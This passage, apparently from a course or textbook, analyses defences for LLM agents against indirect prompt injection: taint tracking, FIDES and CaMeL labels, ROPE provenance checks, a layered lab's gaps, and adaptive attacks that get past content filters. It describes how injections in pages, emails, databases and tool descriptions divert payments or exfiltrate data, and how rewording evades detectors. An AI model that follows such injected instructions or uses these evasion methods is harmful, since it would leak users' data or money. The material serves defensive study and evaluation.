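Costa and colleagues' own system, FIDES, combines integrity labels with confidentiality labels that list who may read each piece of data. When the agent combines two pieces, only people on both lists may read the result. If S is the set of permitted readers and R the set of people who would receive a message, the program may send it only if

R ⊆ S.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

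{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore can't send Marco a reply without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in, it could.

FIDES runs the usual agent loop, so it doesn't need a complete program in advance. When a tool returns text less trusted than the model's context, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or ask a second model, which has no tools, to extract information from it. It can also open the variable and read the text, but that taints the context.

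Costa and colleagues compared clean utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent, policy enforced | FIDES, policy enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent. They counted none against either agent with the policy on, after excluding cases that AgentDojo misjudged or the policy permitted. The policy therefore provides the security, and hiding text in variables recovers some of the lost utility. Travel is the exception because its policies let many tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the ordinary agent loses little utility, and because GPT-4o often misuses FIDES's variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES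 completed 68% of the travel tasks.

Like CaMeL, FIDES does not stop an observer from inferring private data from the sequence of tool calls. Costa and colleagues say that preventing this would require blocking almost every call an outsider could observe once the agent has read anything private.

### ROPE: matching against trusted text

ROPE does match text, but in the safe direction. It requires a sensitive argument to appear in a trusted source, whereas a search for tainted phrases trusts any argument it can't link to an untrusted one. If a model rewrites an attacker's address, ROPE still refuses it, because the new version doesn't appear in any trusted text either. It works in four steps:

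1. Before deployment, a model lists the tools that change something or send data, marks their sensitive arguments, such as recipients and payees, and gives each a default rule. A person reviews the list.
2. At the start of a task, a model reads the user's request, but no tool results, and adjusts the rules to suit it.
3. While the agent works, ordinary code collects text from the sources that the rules accept.
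4. Before a call that changes something or sends data, the code checks each sensitive argument against its rule.

Depending on the rule, an argument may come from the user's request, from an authenticated source that the user named, or from fields in the user's own records that outsiders can't write to. If C is the collected text that a rule accepts, the value v passes when

v occurs whole in some c ∈ C.

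"Whole" means that "shop.example" doesn't pass just because a trusted text contains "myshop.example". Some arguments have other rules. The target of an irreversible deletion must be named in the request, while the body of an email can usually contain anything.

In one AgentDyn task, the user asks the agent to download a document that Lily linked to in an email and send her a summary. DRIFT, which plans from the request alone, guessed Lily's address and then rejected the correct one because it didn't match the guess. ROPE accepted both the link and the address because they came from Lily's authenticated email. An attacker could pose as Lily in an email, but the mail system would record a different sender.

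On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent had a clean utility of 46.7% and an attack success rate of 49.6%. ROPE lowered these to 36.7% and 0.3%. Among the defences that kept attack success low, DRIFT had the next-best clean utility, at 18.3%. Some of ROPE's advantage depends on having a strong model adjust the rules, and Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they used Gemini 3 Flash instead, it loosened 67 default rules and attack success rose to 5.8%. A setting that forbids any loosening reduced attack success to zero, but clean utility with the cheaper models was then only 15% to 18%.

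ROPE proves that a value appears in an accepted source, but not that the agent is using it correctly. If Lily's email also contains a colleague's address, an injection might still cause the agent to send the summary to the colleague.

### Wrong labels at the source

All of these designs rely on someone labelling the sources correctly. Costa and colleagues avoided this difficulty in their test by marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. No attacks succeeded, which shows that the system carries and enforces labels properly, given correct labels. A company that labels its own data won't know in advance which fields an attacker will use.

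A developer can forget a label. When Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explained that a tool without a label counted as trusted and public. According to Microsoft's later documentation, the output of such a tool is untrusted and public by default. This default fails closed for integrity but still fails open for confidentiality. If a developer forgets to label a customer database, its records count as public, and a tool that checks only confidentiality will accept them.

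Broad labels also cause errors. GitHub's MCP server can now label content from private repositories as trusted and content from public ones as untrusted. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's text gets a trusted label. Anything a user pastes into a chat gets one too. FIDES and ROPE also treat tool descriptions as trusted, so neither design's guarantee covers FinBot's exfiltration lab, where the attacker rewrites a tool description.

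Labels can also disappear between agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The coordinator put a summary of the database into its written request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read an instruction planted in the database and added an email to an outsider.

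The repair sends instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The benchmark's attacks rarely exploit this flaw, but an attacker who knows about it could target it.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after an injection classifier clears it, but they warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. An attack that gets past the classifier would be labeled trusted, which is worse than having no classifier.

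### Tasks that untrusted text must decide

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sort requests by how much the user leaves open. Some requests specify the action and every detail. Others specify the action but leave the agent to find a detail, such as the amount on a bill. The most open requests, such as "do what this email asks", leave even the action to the content. According to the paper, people typically use agents for the less precise kinds of request because they want to delegate the details.

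In one AgentDyn task, a user asks the agent to visit an electricity company's website, get the bill and pay it. The payee's account number appears only in the bill, which ROPE treats as untrusted text that anyone could have written. ROPE therefore blocks the payment, as it would if an attacker had changed the number. In tests without attacks, ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the failed runs. Of those 96 runs, 83 involved a legitimate value that appeared only in untrusted text.

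The designers offer several ways around this problem:

- **Ask a narrow question.** FIDES can have its second model answer only yes or no. To add a meeting from an email to a calendar, the planner first learns whether the email contains a meeting request, then passes the details along in a variable without reading them. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but one bit leaves no room for a new instruction. This doesn't help with the electricity bill, because an account number can't be reduced to a yes or no.
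- **Ask the user.** CaMeL can request approval for the call, which depends on the user noticing a wrong account number.
- **Find a trusted source.** ROPE could accept the account number if the user had included it in the request or had paid the same account before. A bill with a digital signature could also qualify if the user had named the company.

None of these covers a request to follow whatever instructions a stranger's document contains. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem in the area because nobody has a principled account of which ones an agent can do safely.

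### Harm through text alone

Saxton's fake council page included instructions for AI assistants to describe a £52 subscription as free. Under CaMeL or FIDES, the model that reads the page can still repeat this false claim in its summary. The summary is labelled untrusted, but the program lets it through because showing it to the user isn't a consequential call.

Text of this kind accounts for most of the 51 fixed attacks that got past ROPE across all its tests. In 23, the agent's reply recommended a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In another 21, the agent put the attacker's content into a message to a legitimate recipient, for example by sending a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. The other seven involved an argument that the user had left entirely to untrusted text.

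The designers mostly reply that such attacks are outside their scope. The CaMeL paper says the system doesn't try to prevent them, and Ma and colleagues say that no defence limited to tool calls can stop a misleading reply. Costa and colleagues note that a policy could also require the body of a message to be trusted, but that would prevent staff from using the support agent to email summaries of outside pages.

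The labels can still be useful here. They record that a summary came from an outside page, so the program can show this beside the summary, with a link to the page. Staff then have a reason to check a price before quoting it to a customer.

### What a short lab can teach

Students can build the simplest form of taint tracking in an afternoon, because it needs only one label for the whole context:

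```
context = TRUSTED

before each call:
    if the call is consequential and context is UNTRUSTED:
        refuse

after each result:
    if label(result) is UNTRUSTED:
        context = UNTRUSTED
```

Learners can use stub tools and a hostile page to see the program block an email even though the address is on the recipient list. They can then ask for a summary by email, which the program also blocks. Changing the page's label to "trusted" lets the attack through again, which shows how much the defence depends on the label. If there is time, they can hide the page in a variable, have a second model summarise it, and send the summary without tainting the context.

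Microsoft supplies two sample agents that would save some of this work. One handles hostile emails, and the other tries to post private files to a public channel. Its framework can also track labels without blocking anything, so students can run ordinary tasks and count how many the policy would have stopped. The feature is experimental and, according to Microsoft's documentation, works only in Python so far.

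A short lab leaves too little time to build CaMeL's interpreter, test an agent for side channels or label a real company's data, but students can practise labelling on the shop's data. For each field the support agent reads, they write down who can change it. An order number comes from the shop's own system, but the delivery note comes from the customer, so the two need different labels even though they arrive in the same database record.

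## A layered lab traced call by call

Engineers usually combine several of these defences so that an attack that gets past one still faces another. *Prompt Injection Defense Engineering*, a course module for senior engineers, teaches this approach with a TypeScript exercise. The module lists no author or date, though its teaching document, *Module B2 — Prompt Injection Defense Engineering*, cites a source from June 2026.

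*Lab Specification — Module B2* allows 90 to 120 minutes for the exercise. Students protect a fictional support agent with almost the same four tools as the shop's agent. They label untrusted text, write an enforcement point with several checks, and replay six test cases. The specification includes all the code, so anyone can work out the results by reading it.

### The order of checks

The enforcement point is a function that receives a proposed tool call and all the text in the model's context. In outline, it does this:

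```
check(call, context):
    if call.tool is not in TOOLS: refuse
    if an argument breaks a rule for that tool: refuse

    copied = the arguments contain the opening
             of any tainted text in the context
    if copied and impact is high:   refuse
    if copied and impact is medium: ask for approval

    score = detector(arguments)
    if score > 0.9 and impact is not low: ask for approval

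    allow
```

The list of tools gives each one an impact level and, in three cases, a rule for an argument:

| Tool | Impact | Argument rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch a page | Low | None |
| Read a file | Medium | The path starts with the approved folder |
| Query the database | Medium | The command starts with SELECT and contains no semicolon or word such as DELETE |
| Send mail | High | The recipient is one of two company addresses |

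A tool for running Python is deliberately missing, so the first check refuses any call to it. The argument rules have some of the same gaps as the shop's first policy. For example, the mail rule doesn't check the cc field.

The taint check treats everything except the system prompt as tainted, including the user's own message. It searches the call's arguments for the first 64 characters of each tainted text, ignoring texts of 12 characters or fewer.

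The detector stands in for a language model, so that students don't need access to one. It searches the arguments for eight patterns, and a match scores 0.6. A long run of letters and digits that might be encoded text scores 0.7. To score above the 0.9 threshold, the arguments must contain "ignore" followed somewhere by "instructions", together with a word such as "send" or "email". A score of 0.7 is too low to stop a call, although the lab's instructions suggest that the detector will catch an encoded attack.

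### Which check decides each case

Each test case consists of some context and a tool call that a misled model might propose:

| Context | Proposed call | Deciding check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the agent to mail out secrets | Mail to an outsider | Recipient list | Refused |
| A fetched page hides an instruction in a comment | Mail to an outsider | Recipient list | Refused |
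| A page tells the agent to mail a file as its next step | Mail to an outsider | Recipient list | Refused |
| A page contains an encoded instruction | Mail to an outsider | Recipient list | Refused |
| A page contains a Python command | Run Python | Tool list | Refused |
| The user asks for a summary of a support ticket | Fetch a page on the company's site | None | Allowed |

The taint check and the detector never refuse a call, because all five hostile calls fail before reaching them. Yet the teaching document says that taint tracking "does the real work", and students have to explain in their notes why it catches an injection that has fooled the model.

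It would not catch these injections even without the two lists. If a student removes the recipient rule and adds Python to the permitted tools, all five hostile calls run. In the second call, the page opens with ordinary article text and the email quotes a passage from further down, so the opening never appears in the arguments. In the fifth, the page opens with a few words introducing the command, but the call contains only the command. The encoded attack scores zero on the detector because the email contains a run of only 27 letters and digits, and the pattern requires 40.

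Students could easily miss this. They have to report which layer stopped each attack, but the test program prints only whether the call ran. The function returns a reason with each refusal, but the program discards it. A one-line change to print the reason would show that the recipient list blocked four calls and the tool list blocked one.

The test program's undefended agent is also just a function that approves every call, so the attack success rate always falls from 100% to zero. The teaching document suggests reporting a fall from 50% to 2%, but those numbers are only an example. No model takes part in the tests, so they can't measure how often an injection would lead one to propose these calls. They are useful for checking whether ordinary code refuses five known calls, but the result isn't an attack success rate for an agent.

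### Three more cases

Three further calls, traced through the same code, give less reassuring results.

**A reworded message to an approved recipient.** A fetched page falsely claims that a customer is owed a refund. The model rewords the claim and emails it to the company's support address. The function allows the call because the tool is on the allowlist, the recipient is approved, and the message contains neither the page's opening nor any of the detector's phrases.

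The taint check can miss even a word-for-word copy of the page's opening. Before searching the arguments, the program converts them to JSON, a data format that writes a line break as two ordinary characters. It doesn't convert the page's first 64 characters in the same way, so if they include a line break, the check finds no match.

**Private data in a web address.** The agent has read a customer's record, and an injection gets it to fetch an address on the attacker's site that contains the customer's name. The page-fetching tool has no argument rule, and its impact is low, so neither the taint check nor the detector can block the call, even if they flag it. The function allows the call, and the name reaches the attacker's log.

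The function can't refuse any call to this tool. The lab's only benign case uses the same tool, so that case would pass no matter how many legitimate requests the checks blocked elsewhere.

The lab can block an honest request when the agent quotes it in full. A customer types "Please tell support that my parcel has not arrived", and the agent tries to email support with that sentence in the body. The recipient is approved, but the function blocks the email because sending mail is a high-impact action and the body contains the opening of the customer's message, which counts as tainted. If the customer had first typed a greeting on a separate line, the line break would have hidden the match and the email would have gone out.

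| Added case | Tool list | Argument rule | Taint check | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded false claim, mailed to support | Passes | Passes | No match | Score 0 | Allowed |
| Customer's name in a fetched address | Passes | No rule | Can't refuse | Can't refuse | Allowed |
| Customer's own words, mailed to support | Passes | Passes | Match | Not reached | Refused |

The function gets all three cases wrong. Treating the user's message as trusted would correct the third. The first needs a different kind of check because paraphrasing defeats a literal match, as the teaching document acknowledges. The document proposes that the detector compare meanings instead, but the detector receives only the call's arguments, not the page, so it has nothing to compare them with.

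### A case for every layer

A better set of tests would include at least one attack that only the taint check can stop, and one for each of the other layers. Pairing each attack with a similar honest request also measures what the layer costs:

| Layer | Attack that only this layer stops | Similar honest request | Result for the honest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | A page gets the agent to run Python | Read a help file in the approved folder | Allowed |
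| Recipient list | A page gets the agent to mail an outsider | Tell support about a broken link, in the agent's words | Allowed |
| Taint check | The opening of a hostile page, copied into a mail to support | A customer's own words, quoted to support | Refused |
| Detector | A later passage telling support to ignore its refund instructions and send money | A complaint that a courier said to ignore the label's instructions and send the parcel back | Held for approval |

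The lab's code stops all four attacks but lets through only two of the four legitimate requests. On the original six cases, it also stops every attack and appears to block no legitimate requests.

The lab's optional last task nearly provides a test case for the taint check. Students plant text in the agent's memory, have the agent use it in an email, and then change the label on memory to "trusted" to see whether the attack now succeeds. If they reuse the outsider's address from the earlier cases, the recipient list blocks the email both before and after the change. To see a difference, the email has to go to an approved address and copy the opening of the memory entry exactly.

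Testing honest requests matters more as the number of layers grows. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 66 configurations, most of them combinations of two to four defences, on an agent in AgentDojo. Without defences, the agent completed 80% of ordinary tasks, and 13.3% of attacks succeeded. One combination of four defences stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks. With a lighter pair, which marked where outside text begins and ends and restricted the agent's tools, 0.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 77.5% of ordinary tasks.

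The tests also need to count requests for human approval separately from refusals. The lab's test program counts both as blocked, although a person may approve a harmful call. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) used language models to judge 560 harmful agent actions. One judge missed 1.4% of them if sending an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it didn't.

### Switching layers off

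An engineer can find out what a layer contributes by switching it off and repeating the tests. For the lab's five original attacks, the code gives these results:

| Switched off | Attacks refused, of 5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 |
| Taint check | 5 |
| Detector | 5 |
| Taint check and detector | 5 |
| Tool list | 4 |
| Recipient list | 1 |
| Tool list and recipient list | 0 |

Switching off the tool list here means adding Python to it without an argument rule. Switching off any one layer lets exactly one of the four paired attacks through. Switching off the taint check would also let the customer's message reach support.

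Removing a layer can be ambiguous in a more complicated system, because the engineer has to decide what happens to the inputs that layer would have judged. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied this problem in BARBICAN, a gateway they built to screen prompts and tool calls. Its early stages decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a classifier. Of the 25,000 prompts they ran through the gateway, 7,453 reached the classifier.

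Switching the classifier off and treating those prompts as allowed changed 674 of the gateway's final decisions. Leaving the prompts unresolved, so that the gateway blocked most of them by default, changed 135. Only 12 changed under the gateway's own procedure for a missing classifier. The classifier's measured effect therefore depends on how the test handles those prompts when the classifier is off.

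Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also recommend leaving the layer in place and making it always give the same answer. Making the classifier always answer "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, while making it always answer "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. The classifier's answers could therefore affect only 152 prompts, all of them attacks. A more accurate classifier had almost no room to help, because the gateway's later rules blocked nearly everything the classifier called benign. A stronger classifier correctly recognised 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway still blocked them all.

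The same test is easy to apply to the TypeScript lab. The results of the six original cases stay the same whether the taint check always returns "tainted" or always returns "clean", because the five attacks never reach it and it can't stop the benign call to a low-impact tool. The six cases therefore can't distinguish a working taint check from one that ignores its input. The same is true of the detector.

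### Adding a live model

Prewritten calls are still useful for testing code, since they run in seconds and give the same result every time. But they can't test defences that work only by changing what the model does. For example, the lab has students write a function that puts tags around untrusted text. The test program never calls that function, and even if it did, there would be no model to read the tags.

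Testing with a live model also exposes conflicts between layers. Chen and colleagues examined all 38 ordinary tasks that failed under their four-defence combination and attributed 30 of the failures to interactions between defences. A layer that cleans tool results might remove the evidence a later layer needs to approve a call, and markers added to outside text might corrupt a file's identifier. Repairing how information passed between layers raised task completion from 5% to 35%, with no successful attacks. The repaired combination still completed far fewer tasks than the lighter pair.

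The effect of a layered defence on ordinary tasks also depends on the model. Aljumaily and colleagues combined policy checks, human approval and taint tracking on two models and recorded no successful attacks on either. With these defences, Qwen2.5-7B completed every ordinary task, while the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B completed 44%, slightly fewer than with no defence.

To add a live model to the lab, an instructor could keep the stub tools and place each hostile text where the agent will read it. Students would first run each attack with all the checks off, as a baseline. They would then turn the checks on and repeat each attack and each honest request several times, recording the reason for every refusal. The agent may respond to a refusal by trying a different call, such as emailing support instead of an outsider, so the log has to continue until the task ends.

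### Layers that share a blind spot

The course argues that an attack must defeat all its layers at once, and that this is difficult because each layer fails under different conditions. A common calculation makes the same assumption. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, if layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets through with probability

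m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would then miss only 1% together.

But suppose that 8 out of 100 attacks are in a language that neither filter can read. Both filters miss all eight. Each also misses two of the other 92, so each misses ten in total, or 10%. If the misses among those 92 are independent, the expected number of attacks that get past both filters is

8 + 92 × (2/92)² ≈ 8.04.

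That is about eight times the number you get by multiplying the two rates. A third filter with the same blind spot would still leave eight attacks. A recipient list that missed 30% of attacks, whatever their language, would leave about 2.4. The list is much less accurate than either filter, but it contributes more because it doesn't share their weakness.

Yang found a similar pattern in tests on real models. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their errors were independent, 1.1% of the harmful actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did. Pairing one of these judges with a set of pattern rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Using judges from different companies helped little.

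A similar effect appears in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who tested programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on difficult inputs. Later researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures.

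Choosing a different kind of layer isn't enough if that layer is weak. Yang's rules missed 53% of actions involving cloud services, which they didn't cover well. Every layer missed most of the risky commands in another team's collection, and the failures of the rules and the judges overlapped more there. Yang's actions were also fixed in advance. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched and then work on fooling the judge.

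Overlapping layers can still reduce the damage. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against attempts to extract secrets. Several defences that relied on the model's own behaviour leaked when combined, but the worst leak scored 0.10 for severity, compared with at least 0.9 for each defence alone. An output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks.

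In the TypeScript lab, the taint check and the detector both look for particular wording in the arguments, so a reworded version of the false refund claim gets past both. The recipient list doesn't stop it either, because support is an approved address. A second detector that searched for more phrases would probably miss the claim too.

The rule that gives the whole context one label would stop it, however the email was worded. The lab would first have to label the user's message as trusted, or the rule would block every email as soon as the user typed anything. The tests would also need several legitimate emails written after the agent had read a web page, to measure how many the rule wrongly blocks.

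## Testing defences with attacks that adapt

Many published attack success rates for these defences come from static attacks. When researchers let the attacker revise a failed attempt and try again, most content filters do far worse. Tool-call constraints have held up better, though fewer people have tried to break them.

### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

AgentDojo's standard attack is a single template that presents the attacker's goal as an important message from the user, which the agent must deal with first. A filter that recognises the template can score perfectly and still miss the same request in other words. A model can also score well because it has learned the template, and Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) suspect in *AgentDyn* that developers have trained newer models on it.

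Larger collections of attacks help less than one might expect from their size. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different texts of 50 tokens. Almost all of those texts are gibberish, so covering the techniques that work matters more than size. Contestants in LLMail-Inject, a public contest with adaptive attackers, favoured techniques that common agent benchmarks under-represent.

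In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past all eight defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### Attackers who know the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

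Every attack followed the same cycle: propose a text, score the result, and use the best attempts to write new ones. The team ran this cycle in four ways. The first used the model's gradients to choose tokens, the second trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, the third had a language model rewrite the best earlier texts, and the fourth relied on people.

Depending on the test, the attackers could inspect the model's internals, see its output probabilities or see only its final output. In attacks on filters, the rewriting model also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, because they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in 24 hours. Their results therefore show whether an attacker can break a defence, but give little indication of how much computing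 power that takes.

They tested eight of the defences on agents, using 80 cases from AgentDojo. These are the results for the rewriting attack:

| Defence | Type | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's model | Content filter | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Content filter | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Content filter | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Content filter | 71% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | Above 95% |
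| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Model trained to ignore injections | 96% |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Students in Google's lab install Model Armor as their filter.

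Many of the texts that got past the filters contained no obvious attempt to override anything. One presented the attacker's goal as a routine office procedure that went with the user's task. A filter strict enough to block such texts would also block much ordinary business writing. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one layer, because they stop careless attackers.

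Human attackers, as a group, did better than the automated attacks. More than 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a selected subset, the rewriting attack succeeded in 69% of cases and the contestants succeeded in all of them. The contestants' result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that a typical person would do better than the rewriting attack.

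None of the twelve defences in the study constrains tool calls, which is an important gap for anyone building an agent. The study therefore gives no evidence about Progent, CaMeL or a simple recipient list.

### AutoDojo: an attacker who sees only success

Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo to test both kinds of defence against a weaker and more realistic attacker. This attacker can write text somewhere the agent will read, such as a hotel review, but doesn't know which defence is present or what the user will ask. The attacker finds out only how many attacks succeed. Someone trying to redirect payments, for example, can count the payments that arrive but never learns why the other attempts failed.

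The attacker needs one text that works for many users. If C is a set of user requests that lead the agent to the same text x, the score is

S(x) = Σ_{c ∈ C} 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c after reading x],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The program searches for a high score like this:

1. It tests some known injections on the defended agent and ranks them by score.
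2. A language model, the optimiser, reads the ranking and suggests why some texts worked and others didn't.
3. The optimiser writes one new injection, usually a variation on a successful one.
4. The program tests the new text on the agent and adds it to the ranking.

Steps 2 to 4 run six times for each target, and the best new text becomes the final attack. The main tests covered ten defences, five models and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel settings. The researchers left out the workspace setting because agents there often completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The results for GPT-4o-mini were:

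| Defence | Clean utility | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder to ignore instructions in tool results | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI's model | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
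| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard would look perfect in a test with only the static attack. In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker tried to divert the payment. PIGuard detected the static injection and deleted almost all of it. The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill with a notice that the payment details had changed. No sentence in it read as an order to an AI, so PIGuard passed it unchanged and the agent paid the attacker.

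Some rates are lower for the adaptive attack because its final text had to be new, even if a known injection worked better. A real attacker would use whichever text worked best, so an engineer should plan for at least the higher of the two rates, which is 8.2% for Progent.

The undefended agent completed 38 of the 57 user tasks, compared with 36 with Progent, 25 with PIGuard and 15 with CaMeL. PIGuard lowered the count by deleting harmless sentences that the agent needed. CaMeL stopped every attack, but most users would find an agent that completes about a quarter of their tasks unusable. Progent gave the best combination of security and utility here, along with ROPE, which several of the same researchers designed.

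**Attacker effort.** Attacks on PIGuard succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds of optimisation and only 30.8% after twelve. The optimiser was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash did nearly as well, with 26.2%.

When the optimiser also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate fell to 23.4%, because it wrote texts that passed the filter but no longer made the agent follow the injected instructions. The attacker's knowledge therefore doesn't explain why Nasr and colleagues reached 71% against the same filter. They used a different agent model, other tasks and far more computing power. The agent model alone can make a large difference. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, AutoDojo's attack on PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time.

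Ma and colleagues ran each configuration once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. When they developed the attacks on Progent and DRIFT, they also ran the defences with a cheaper model than the one used in the final test. An attacker who could practise on the real configuration might do better.

### Vague requests are the most exposed

Attacks succeeded more often when the user left more for the agent to find out. Ma and colleagues compared their three kinds of request, and adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini had these success rates:

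| Defence | Everything specified | Details left open | Action left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI's model | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, the attacker only has to add an item. The item doesn't need to contradict the user or address the AI, so a filter has little to detect. Progent and DRIFT do better because, on many of these tasks, they permit only tools that read data. That restriction also prevents the agent from doing what the genuine list requires.

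The last column is based on only four user tasks and 24 attack cases, so 54.2% means 13 successes. A second set of tests, on AgentDyn, had twelve such tasks. The pattern held there for shopping and managing code on GitHub, but not for everyday errands, where more than 66% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded however precise the request was.

Testing the support agent only with precise requests, such as "summarise the returns page", would therefore give too favourable a result. Staff will also write vague requests, such as "sort out this complaint", so the test set should include those too.

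### A small independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that sells agent security tools based on the same general approach as Progent. They repeated Progent's evaluation using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times.

| Measure | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, attack aimed at it |
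|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success, workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Utility under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's policy. It described the harmful action as a routine, already approved step to get the model to add a rule permitting it. However, the attack success rate fell. The researchers think the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

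They list several reasons for caution. The model is weak, the sample is small, and they tried only one hand-written attack. They designed it for Progent but did not revise it after watching it fail, so it was not fully adaptive. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the model ignored every injection there even without a defence. Excluding that setting, the averages are 38.7% with no defence, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the special attack.

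The researchers also never ran the special attack on the undefended agent, so the 2.6% success rate could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. AutoDojo's 7.7% is better evidence because its attacker had six chances to improve, and the same search reached 52.4% with no defence.

In this test, Progent required about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the agent completed far fewer of the users' tasks under attack. In the Slack setting, utility under attack fell from 47.5% to 20.8%.

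### Longer tasks and automated attacks

AgentDojo's tasks are short and mostly predictable, and only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to correct this. Its 60 tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each includes a helpful instruction in outside content, such as a request to log in on a checkout page. The attacker's text appears only where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in an advertisement on a web page.

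With GPT-4o, most of the defences either let attacks through or stopped the agent from working:

| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI's model | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
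| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

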